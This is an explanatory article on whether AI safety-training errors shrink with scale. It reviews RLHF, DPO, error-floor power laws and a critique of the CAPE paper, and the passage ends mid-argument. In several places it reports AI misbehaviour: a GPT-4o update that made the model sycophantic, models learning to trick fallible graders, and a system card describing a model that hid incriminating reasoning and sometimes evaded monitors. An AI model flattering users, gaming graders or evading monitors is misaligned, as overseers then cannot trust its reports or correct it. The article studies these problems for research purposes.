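# Which errors in AI safety training shrink as models and compute grow?

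## What are scale, post-training and an error floor?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, which turns the network into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model honest, harmless and obedient to its developer's rules.

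After safety training, a model may still flatter its user, invent a source or help with something it should refuse. As developers build larger models and use more compute (the total arithmetic that training requires), some of these errors may shrink while others stay the same. One proposal sorts post-training errors into these two groups.

### From predicting text to following rules

During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. The average penalty is called the loss. The loss does not measure truth or harm, and a network that predicts internet text well will also predict the falsehoods in it well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this point about OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training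 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and described a three-step remedy.

Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called fine-tuning on examples. Contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The ranking, reward model and adjustment together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

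The obvious danger is that the language model drifts towards odd answers which the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift, and they measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here q(y) is the probability of an answer y under the starting model, p(y) is its probability under the trained model, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the starting model responds to a bad business plan with flattery half the time and frank criticism the other half, and training raises the frank share to 90%. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training had left the probabilities unchanged, it would be zero. Training that raised the flattering share to 90% would also give 0.37, because KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model, not whether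 the change was good.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference data, records of which of two answers a rater preferred, but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it still depends entirely on the raters' choices.

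In AI feedback, a language model does some of the raters' work. Developers give it written principles, it picks whichever of two answers fits them better, and developers use its choices in training as they would use human choices. In some versions, the model also criticises and rewrites its own drafts according to the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewrites. Anthropic aimed the post-training of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, at the values in a written constitution. It also pays crowd workers to choose between answers, so a developer can use both principles and human preferences.

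Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces opinion with a verifier, a program or model that tests an answer against a stated rule. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess puzzles, where the model earns a reward of 1 if every move matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Verifiers can also check mathematical answers and computer code.

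All of these methods can be used for safety training, though strictly checkable rewards mostly teach skills, because few programs can test whether an answer was honest or kind. Flattery is an example of how less strict rewards can affect a model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more eager to please, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, and the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. For its next major model, OpenAI scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the flattery score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145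 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the comparable new model. The models differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward. Still, OpenAI used reinforcement learning in both cases, and the most visible change was to the reward signal.

### The power law with a floor

The mathematics for asking how errors change with growth comes from pretraining. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their loss with a constant plus two shrinking terms, one for the size of the model and one for the amount of training text. The constant stands for the unpredictability of text itself: even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will pick. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses a version with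 a single resource, compute, and the same form can describe any error:

error = floor + A × R^(−α)

R is the amount of the resource being increased, in any convenient unit. The floor is the error that remains however large R becomes. A is the removable part of the error when R equals 1, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as R grows.

In an invented example, a small model flatters its user in 20% of test conversations, and R is model size in multiples of that small model. If the floor is 4%, A is 16% and α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in size halves the removable part of the error, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half. The error falls from 20% to 12%, then 8%, then 6%, and never goes below 4%. A second law, for comparison, has no floor, with A at 20% and α at 0.2.

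| Model size (smallest model = 1) | Error with a 4% floor | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3% | 1.3% |

Ordinary measurement noise would hide the difference over the first three rows, which is about as much range as many experiments cover. The difference matters because growth will eventually remove nearly all the flattery in only one of the two cases.

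The same ambiguity arises with real data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of pretraining results and looked for curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. When projected to 300 times the largest training compute, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the field's best-known error floor at 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of their data from a published chart, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and revised the estimate to 1.82. The correction matters because the floor makes up most of a good model's loss. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original unrounded constants leave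 about 0.23 of loss above the floor for further growth to remove, while the corrected constants leave about 0.16, nearly a third less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and data robust, so a fitted law can be a good guide to that division even when it estimates the floor poorly.

### Four resources that can grow

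"Scale" can refer to different resources, so a claim that an error falls with scale means little unless the resource is specified. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Pretraining compute depends on both model size and the amount of training text, at roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Models trained with the same compute can therefore differ in size. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on far more text, and it performed better on a wide range of tests.

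Post-training compute is budgeted separately from pretraining compute, and researchers have not agreed on how performance improves as it grows. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits it with an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. The error floor is 100% minus that ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-curve and a line with no ceiling, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain, both fitted the observed range well. Shen and colleagues explain that researchers cannot reliably estimate the ceiling from a run that stops before the curve flattens. In their chess experiments with a model of 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, because reinforcement learning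 adds little to a weak starting model and more to a strong one.

The amount of feedback, meaning the number of worked examples, ratings or rankings, is the resource that most directly concerns safety training. It can matter far more than model size. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without that training. The benefit of more feedback also depends on the kind of error. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding and similar tasks. Formatting mistakes nearly stopped declining after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining with more examples. These are errors of skill rather than safety, but they occurred in the same models under the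 same training, so a single measure of "post-training error" would have averaged two quite different curves.

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same people under the same instructions will average out their lapses of attention, but any bias they share will remain.

### Why the pretraining laws do not settle the question

Pretraining loss falls smoothly with scale, but this doesn't imply that safety errors will fall too, because pretraining and safety training have different kinds of targets. In pretraining, the text is both the data and the goal, so each next token is by definition the right answer. Safety training aims at something like honesty, for which nobody can write down a list of right answers. The developer has only a proxy, such as a ranking, a click, or a score from another model. Ouyang and colleagues describe their own method as fitting the model to the stated preferences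 of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

Suppose the raters reliably prefer a flattering answer to an honest one on one prompt in ten. With a larger model or a longer training run, the gap between the model's preferences and the raters' may shrink towards zero, following a power law. The model's error measured against honesty would then approach 10%.

There is evidence that pretraining laws carry over to reinforcement learning when the reward is exact. In the chess experiments, pretraining loss predicted quite well how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and a smaller test on mathematics showed the same pattern. But a chess puzzle has a known solution, so the reward matches the goal, which is usually not true in safety training. When the two differ, more training may teach the wrong behavior. OpenAI notes in its account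 of GPT-5 that models can learn in reinforcement learning to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

A developer about to train a model ten times larger can measure safety only on the models it already has, so it needs to know which errors will fall with size. If an error falls with size, the developer can expect some improvement without changing its methods. If the error comes from the training signal, more compute will not help, and the developer has to spend on better raters, rules or checkers. Even small floors matter, particularly for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* calculates that a 1,000-step process finishes without a fault about 37% of the time at 99.9% reliability per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.99%. The same calculation applies to a safety rule that an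 agent must follow at every step, at least if its lapses are independent of one another.

Forecasters also can't simply read the trend off successive releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI had also made alignment changes at every stage from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the drop, if any, came from size or compute. The new model was also harder to monitor, because it was less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest that misalignment fell. Still, a flag count can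 fall because a model misbehaves less or because its monitors catch less, and extending the count into a forecast doesn't separate the two causes.

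## Which post-training errors were said to fall with scale, and on what evidence?

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) draws an unusually sharp line between post-training errors that shrink with scale and errors that don't. In Capability Achievement via Policy Execution (CAPE), a developer writes requirements as rules that a computer can check, then trains the model on answers that pass. David Ball, of Superficial Labs, argues that training on human preferences stops improving at the point where raters disagree, no matter how much compute is used. He attributes CAPE's remaining errors to the checker and argues that checkers improve as models do.

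In the experiments, a model trained on checked answers broke the checked rules far less often than a model trained on human preferences, and a better checker helped. But Ball trained models of only one size, so the results can't show how either method's errors change as the trained model grows.

### The loop, with one rule

In one of Ball's examples, a model solves word problems with a calculator. Its written working gives 7.095, but it sends 7.1 to the calculator. The loop deals with this in four steps.

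The developer specifies a rule that the number sent to the calculator must equal the number in the working. The rule language allows only operations such as arithmetic, comparison and counting, so that every check finishes and gives the same result on the same input.

A program can't apply this rule to ordinary prose, so a second language model, the extractor, first turns the answer into a structured record of its calculations, tool calls, claims, citations and code. The program then verifies the answer by comparing the two numbers in the record, and reports a violation along with the value the rule requires.

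The method of correction depends on the error. A program can replace a wrong value with the one in the record, changing 7.1 to 7.095. If an answer lacks a required element, the program inserts a template. If the meaning has to change, a language model rewrites as little as possible. Ball reports success rates of 99.7%, 97.3% and 94.6%, respectively. The repaired answer goes through extraction and checking again, and the developer discards it if it still fails.

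The developer fine-tunes the model on the answers that passed, including those that passed only after repair. The model then answers the prompts again, and the loop repeats.

The extractor is the weak point. If it wrongly recorded the calculator's number as 7.095, the faulty answer would pass the rule and enter the training set as a good example.

Some requirements, such as the validity of an argument, depend on meaning rather than on matching items in a record. For these, CAPE uses a learned verifier, a language model trained to score answers against a written rubric that describes each level of quality. Experts label 500 to 1,000 examples with the rubric, and the verifier learns to score answers and point to specific faults. Another model then checks that those faults exist. With this check, verifiers invented faults 4% of the time, compared with 19% without it.

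### Four sources of error

Ball sorts the errors of post-training by where they come from:

| Source of error | Said to fall with scale? | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree about which answer is better | No | Disagreement fixed at 30–50% |
| The training algorithm has a built-in bias | No | Each bias needs its own patch |
| The extractor misreads an answer | Yes | Error fell from 11.4% to 3.2% |
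| The learned verifier misjudges an answer | Yes | "r" rose from 0.71 to 0.87 |

The argument for the first row is that when two people differ over which answer is more helpful, each may be right by their own values. More raters or a larger reward model would then measure the disagreement more precisely without resolving it. Ball calls the resulting ceiling "epistemic, not technical". It is set by how much information the training signal carries about the goal, so more compute on the same signal cannot raise it, whereas better models can raise a ceiling set by the ability of the tools.

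Algorithmic biases come from the formulas used in reinforcement learning. For example, one common formula can penalize a long wrong answer less per token than a short one, which encourages length. Ball says that researchers have patched such biases but not solved them, since each patch may introduce a new problem. Ball also says that extra compute does not systematically reduce these biases, but none of the experiments tests this claim by training with different amounts of compute.

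The table omits incomplete rules, an error source that matters a great deal for safety. Suppose a hospital requires its assistant to recommend only drugs from an approved list. If the assistant picks the wrong drug from the list, even a perfect extractor will pass the answer. Ball accepts that models might satisfy the letter of a rule while violating its spirit, and suggests broader sets of rules and some added preference training. But an incomplete rule is an epistemic ceiling by the definition above, because a larger extractor would only apply it more faithfully. CAPE moves much of the human judgement from rating answers to writing rules, and people can make mistakes in both.

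Learned verifiers also inherit some disagreement from the experts who label their training examples. Ball counts a rubric as precise enough only if the experts' agreement score is above 0.7. The experts reached 0.73 on arguments and 0.71 on mathematical proofs, but 0.68 on code.

### What the experiments found

All the training runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The main comparison covered three tasks: sending exact numbers to a calculator, writing Python code without unsafe commands, and answering questions while citing only the supplied documents. The outcome was the share of answers that broke a rule, averaged here over the three tasks.

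| Method | Where the signal came from | Answers breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 35.1% |
| DPO | Majority vote of five human raters | 13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Correct final answers | 11.6% |
| AI feedback | General written principles | 10.1% |
| AI feedback | Principles specific to the task | 7.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | Rule verdicts | 6.2% |
| DPO | Rule verdicts | 5.8% |
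| CAPE | Rule verdicts, open-weight extractor | 5.6% |
| No training, best of eight answers | Rule verdicts at the time of use | 4.5% |
| CAPE | Rule verdicts, Claude Opus 4.5 as extractor | 2.5% |

Ball's headline result is an 81% reduction, from 13.1% to 2.5%. The difference seems unlikely to be due to chance, since over five runs with different random seeds the standard deviation was 1.6 percentage points for DPO and 0.2 for the better version of CAPE. Curves fitted to the two CAPE versions level off at 5.2% with the open-weight extractor and 2.3% with Claude, so training longer with the same extractor would have lowered the rate very little.

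DPO's violations fell from 13.1% to 5.8% when rule verdicts replaced the raters' choices and the algorithm stayed the same. That is close to the rate for CAPE with the open-weight extractor (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 6.0% over five runs), so the training signal explains most of DPO's higher violation rate. Ball credits the correction step with the remaining difference between 5.8% and 2.5%, but the description of the DPO variant does not name its extractor. If it used the open-weight one, most of that difference came from switching to Claude, and correction reduced violations by about 0.2 points.

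Disagreement among raters also doesn't seem to be the main reason ordinary DPO stopped at 13.1%, since reinforcement learning on correct final answers uses no raters and stopped at 11.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A simpler explanation for both results is that neither training signal provided much information about the rules the experiment later counted. A model can reach the right final answer, or write something people like, and still send a rounded number to the calculator.

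The best-of-eight result gives some support to Ball's view that the checker sets the limit. The untrained model wrote eight answers, and the system kept the first that passed every rule. If the eight attempts failed independently and the checker missed nothing, all eight would fail on about one prompt in 4,300. The actual failure rate was 4.5%, so either the model got certain prompts wrong nearly every time or the checker let violations through.

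A few of the results are closer to what developers usually mean by safety training. On safety and governance rules, such as protecting personal data, DPO had a violation rate of 3.2% and CAPE 0.3%. Ball also compared CAPE with a model that only had the requirement in its prompt. CAPE reduced breaches of personal-data rules from 3.8% to 0.1%, and failures to follow a company's procedure for passing a problem to a human from 34.7% to 4.2%. These are useful gains on rules that someone could write down, but the experiments did not cover open-ended conversation, where flattery and subtler kinds of dishonesty mostly arise.

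Ball doesn't propose abandoning preferences either. Running DPO after CAPE raised the violation rate from 2.5% to 2.9%, but also raised the share of comparisons the model won from 56.1% to 63.7%.

### How much of this varied with scale?

Only the learned verifiers came in several sizes. Ball used verifiers of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to train the same kind of model on arguments, proofs and code. The resulting models' rubric scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose steadily:

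| Verifier size | Arguments | Proofs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 3 billion | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 8 billion | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

This is the paper's best evidence that enlarging some model reduces a post-training error. It covers an eightfold range of sizes, and the trend is the same on all three tasks. But learned verifiers also supplied the scores, and a model trained against a verifier may learn to produce outputs that verifiers score highly, as well as learning to reason.

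The correctness of final answers is a better test, though Ball reports it only for the best version of CAPE and for DPO. CAPE raised correctness from 69.1% to 77.4% on arguments, from 65.8% to 76.2% on proofs and from 71.6% to 80.3% on code. The trained models therefore improved at the tasks, but their relative gains were 12% to 16%, compared with 31% to 40% on the rubric scores.

The comparison between the two extractors is weaker evidence about scale. One was an open-weight model described as having 70 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Opus 4.5, from a different company with different training. Replacing the first with the second cut violations from 5.6% to 2.5%, which shows that a better extractor helps but not how much of the improvement came from size.

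The fall in extraction error from 11.4% to 3.2% is even harder to interpret, because Ball gives the 11.4% only in the summary of error sources and doesn't say which model it refers to. Elsewhere, each percentage point of extraction error corresponds to about 0.8 points of violations. At that rate, an extractor with 11.4% error should have given CAPE a violation rate of about 9%, but the open-weight version's rate was 5.6%, which would imply an extraction error near 7%.

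Extraction error rates do not show a consistent trend either. Ball reports an error rate of 28% for GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 4% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, but also says that error rates were above 30% twelve months before the paper appeared. Together, these figures would mean that extraction got slightly worse between 2023 and the end of 2024, but they probably come from different tests.

Extraction has still very likely improved, which matters because in pilot studies CAPE did no better than preference training when extraction accuracy was below 85%, but consistently better when it was above 90%. Ball attributes the improvement to better instruction following, longer inputs and tools for structured output. Some of these tools prevent a model from producing text in the wrong format, which can work without a larger model. So this trend, like the fall in OpenAI's misbehaviour flags,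 can't be attributed to model size alone.

The results do include one test of more data. Ball trained both methods on random subsets of the examples:

| Share of training data | DPO violations | CAPE violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.8% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 13.1% | 2.5% |

DPO improved by 4.7 percentage points with ten times the data, so its error was not constant over this range. CAPE improved by fewer points, but its violations fell by almost half. Both curves seem to be flattening. DPO's last change, half a point, is smaller than the ordinary variation between its runs, and four measurements are too few to show where either curve would level off.

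### Correlations that change meaning

Several of Ball's central numbers have different labels in the summary and the results. Most are correlation coefficients (r), which measure how closely two quantities move together. An r of 1 means they rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The most important case is r = 0.94, which Ball's abstract presents as the correlation between verification accuracy and model scale. The results section gives it as the correlation between extraction error and rule violations. That correlation concerns whether better checking produces a better-behaved model, and it could be perfect even if larger models were no better at checking. The paper does not report a correlation with model size, which the abstract's claim requires.

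The entry for verifier error, "r: 0.71 → 0.87", appears to combine two different measures. The 0.87 is the correlation between a verifier's scores and expert judgement on arguments, while the 0.71 matches the rubric score of the model trained with the smallest verifier, in the table of sizes above. Ball's claim that larger verifiers agree better with experts is plausible, but Ball gives only one verifier-expert correlation for each task, so readers can't check whether it rose with size, or by how much. They also can't check a reported correlation of 0.93 between verifier accuracy and the quality of the trained model, because verifier accuracy at the smaller sizes is missing.

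The range from 0.84 to 0.87 is also labeled in two different ways, first as the correlation between verifier accuracy and the trained model's quality, and later as the correlation between verifiers and experts.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The abstract reports the 81% reduction for 109,500 examples in six domains, but the reduction applies to only three of those domains, and 97,000 of the examples were training data. The plotted curve for DPO levels off at about 10%, while the average in the tables is 13.1%. DPO's result on the calculator task alone was 10.2%, so the plot may show only that task. Ball also writes that simple rules left the argument, proof and code scores at or below the untrained model's, but the listed scores are 0.01 or 0.02 higher.

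These mistakes don't overturn the main comparison between DPO and CAPE, but they do weaken the claim about scale. The list of error sources marks two as falling with scale, and the evidence for them is an extraction figure given without naming the model and a pair of numbers that measure different things.

### Is rater disagreement fixed at 30–50%?

Ball's own study of raters points the other way. Five people judged 500 model outputs under three conditions. In the first they answered a broad question, such as whether the output was good medical advice. In the second they answered a specific one, such as whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to take them. In the third they ran a rule as a program and reported its verdict. The measure was Fleiss' kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

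κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It rose from 0.42 for the broad question to 0.73 for the specific question and 0.98 for the program.

The final step is less impressive than it looks, since people who run the same program on the same output should report the same result. The step from 0.42 to 0.73 is more interesting because it shows that disagreement depends heavily on the question. This is hard to reconcile with Ball's statement that disagreement stays constant even with expert raters and detailed guidelines. One could reply that the specific question replaced the broad one without answering it, because advice can follow the approved list and still be bad. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to CAPE's rules.

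The 63.2% agreement that Ball reports is inconsistent with the κ of 0.42 if raters answered yes or no, as the sample questions suggest. Chance agreement would then be at least 50%, so κ could be no higher than 0.26. Either the raters had more than two options, or the percentage measures something other than how often pairs of raters agreed.

Ball cites work at Anthropic by Bai, Jones and colleagues for the range of 30–50%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they found that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time, and so disagreed about 37% of the time. That is within the range, but Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. They had also largely let the workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so the result can't show that detailed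 guidelines make no difference.

Other projects found less disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues, whose contractors had passed a screening test, reported that those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group 77.3%. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The disagreement rate is therefore not fixed at 30–50%, but these figures don't establish whether the remaining disagreement sets a lower limit on the trained model's errors.

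Bai and colleagues also found that, across seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models predicted the workers' choices more accurately, and more training data improved accuracy too. This is evidence against the claim that more compute only amplifies the raters' noise. At least part of the error in preference training shrank with scale, though a model that predicts raters well may still not serve the goal behind the ratings.

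### Which models did Ball use?

Ball identifies the trained model as Llama-4-8B-Instruct, the open-weight extractor as Llama-4-70B, and the verifiers as Llama 4 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Meta, which makes the Llama models, does not appear to have released any of these. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025: Scout, with 109 billion parameters in total, and Maverick, with 400 billion. Meta's download page, *Llama 4*, offers only those two. Williams (2026) reports in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that Meta released no language models for the next year, so smaller versions could not have followed before the December paper.

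All four sizes exist in Meta's older Llama 3 series, so Ball may have named the wrong generation, in which case the measurements could still be sound. But anyone repeating the comparison of verifier sizes, the only experiment that varied scale directly, would have to guess which models to use. Ball has released the rules and the format for the extracted records, along with synthetic substitutes for training data that includes private medical information, but not the trained models. No outside group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique in the year since.

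## What would show that a training method has a scaling law?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts an outcome from a resource, such as model size or compute, and stays accurate well outside the range of the data it was fitted to. That accuracy matters more than the fit itself, because almost any falling series of numbers will fit some formula. Ball calls CAPE's behaviour a scaling law under a looser definition, "a predictable relationship between resources and outcomes". That definition would also cover a method whose error stayed at 13% however much compute it used, because a constant error is predictable.

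Research on scaling suggests that, to show a scaling law convincingly, researchers should test several model sizes spanning at least a hundredfold range, with one training recipe and several random seeds. They should state which resource is growing, compare rival formulas for the trend, and predict the result for a larger model left out of the fit. The trend should also hold when they measure the error in a second way.

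Few studies meet this standard. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 quantified a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and only 19 supplied their analysis code. Post-training studies are also limited by the number of models available. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that post-training scaling fits often rest on three to five models, because most families of open models come in only a few sizes.

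### Why the range has to be wide

Suppose a model's error, in percent, follows 2 + 8x^(−0.5), where x is model size in multiples of the smallest model. The floor is 2%. A researcher who measures the error at x = 1, 3 and 10 will find 10%, 6.6% and 4.5%. If they assume there is no floor and draw a power law through the first and last points, they get 10x^(−0.344).

| Model size (x) | True error | Power law with no floor |
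|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.25% | 0.93% |

In the first three rows, the floorless law differs from the true error only at x = 3, by about 0.2 points. That is much smaller than the variation between seeds in DPO's results in the CAPE experiments, which had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Measurements over a short range therefore can't reveal a floor, yet by x = 1,000 the floorless law gives less than half the true error.

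A wider range makes the floor easier to detect. If the researcher adds a measurement at x = 100 and redraws the floorless law from 1 to 100, the new line predicts an error of 5.3% at x = 10, where the true error is 4.5%. That gap is more than three times the old one, and the researcher could detect it by repeating the measurements carefully.

A narrow range of models can also hide a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared two published sets of models on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. One set showed no trend, apparently because its models were too similar in pretraining loss. The other set covered a wider range and showed a clearer trend. In a separate check, only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly or varied too much to show a pattern. These tasks measure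 skill rather than safety, but there is no obvious reason to expect safety scores to be more predictable.

Even a good fit gives little information about the floor if the curve hasn't started to flatten. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to several independent samples of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely.

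This is a particular problem when comparing two methods. The same team compared two network designs that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing between layers. One design did better at the sizes tested. The other was forecast to overtake it at larger sizes if each design was assumed to have its own floor, but never if they were assumed to share one. A forecast that one training method will eventually beat another can depend entirely on this kind of assumption.

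### One recipe and repeated runs

If the larger models in a study also had better data or longer safety training, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes a protocol for measuring how safety training changes with model size, using at least five sizes with the same data and recipe. The Pythia family of open models suits this well because its 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same text in the same order. Qwen2.5 reaches 72 billion parameters, but its models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings.

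The same recipe can use different hyperparameters for different models. These are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, and their best values depend on the model. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. They found a rough law with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

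A single untuned combination of settings would therefore tend to hurt small models more than large ones, and the difference would look like a benefit of scale. Those experiments concerned pretraining. Safety training may be less sensitive to its settings, but a study has to check this.

Researchers also have to define the resource they are scaling. Li and colleagues found that 15 of the papers they surveyed didn't explain how they counted parameters or training compute. In pretraining, differences in counting and tuning helped produce two contradictory recommendations about how much text a larger model needs. *Small-Scale Experiments* treats the counting method as less important, since six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. The ambiguity can be much greater in safety training, where a gain from a larger checker isn't direct evidence about the effect of a larger trained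 model.

Training each model size with several random seeds shows how much of the difference between two sizes is due to chance. Canale calculates how precisely a study can estimate an exponent, which is the slope of a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If σ is the typical scatter around that line, measured in the natural logarithm of the outcome, the 95% interval for the exponent is ±0.87σ with five sizes and ±0.63σ with seven. Both figures assume sizes spaced evenly on the logarithmic axis over a hundredfold range.

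If the results typically miss the line by about 20%, σ is about 0.2, so five sizes give the exponent to within 0.17 and seven to within 0.13. For a margin of 0.1, the scatter can be at most about 11% with five sizes or 16% with seven. More seeds reduce the part of the scatter that comes from chance, but they can't replace more sizes, because a hundred runs at one size contain no information about the slope.

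### Rival formulas and a prediction made in advance

A good fit is weak evidence for a formula if nobody has tried others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models to compare four formulas for how high post-trained models can score with a given amount of pretraining compute: a constant score regardless of compute, a series of steps, an S-shaped curve and a more flexible curve. Each formula estimated the score that 98% of models would not exceed. The team fitted each one to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

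| Formula | Average miss on later models |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.6 points |
| Steps | 2.8 points |
| Flexible curve | 2.4 points |
| S-curve | 2.2 points |

The miss is the difference between 98% and the actual share of later models at or below the line. The flexible curve fitted the original models about as well as the S-curve but did slightly worse on the later ones, which often happens when a formula is too flexible.

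The most important comparison for safety researchers to include is with a constant, which predicts the same result at every scale. If a constant predicts new results almost as well as a formula that includes scale, the data give little reason to think that scale matters. Here scale did matter, though including it reduced the prediction error from 3.6 to 2.2 points, a smaller improvement than a plot of rising scores might suggest.

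The S-curve stayed within 2 points on four of the six tests. On difficult mathematics, later models beat the earlier curve at the same compute, probably because training methods had improved. A law fitted to an older training method can go out of date in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only within the range of compute it already covered, so their results show that a law can hold over time, but not that it extends to larger models.

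Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting their formulas to 47 models that used no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, then predicting the scores of 30 models that used more. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that did not exist yet, and in September they checked those predictions against 20 new releases, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Predictions based on a model's general benchmark scores were accurate, and considerably better than those based on compute alone. Publishing a prediction in advance prevents researchers from choosing the formula after seeing the results, even unintentionally.

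Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far such a prediction can reach, and only 13 of the 51 papers in their survey trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. If a prediction holds for a model ten times larger, that is good evidence for a law over that range, but much weaker evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

### When several failures share one score

Many safety scores add different failures together, and this can mislead even a careful fit. Suppose a developer wants to bring two failures below a fixed rate, and the number of training examples this takes grows with model size. For flattery it grows with an exponent of 0.5, and for exploiting flaws in the grader it grows with an exponent of 1. In this invented case, flattery takes up most of the effort at first:

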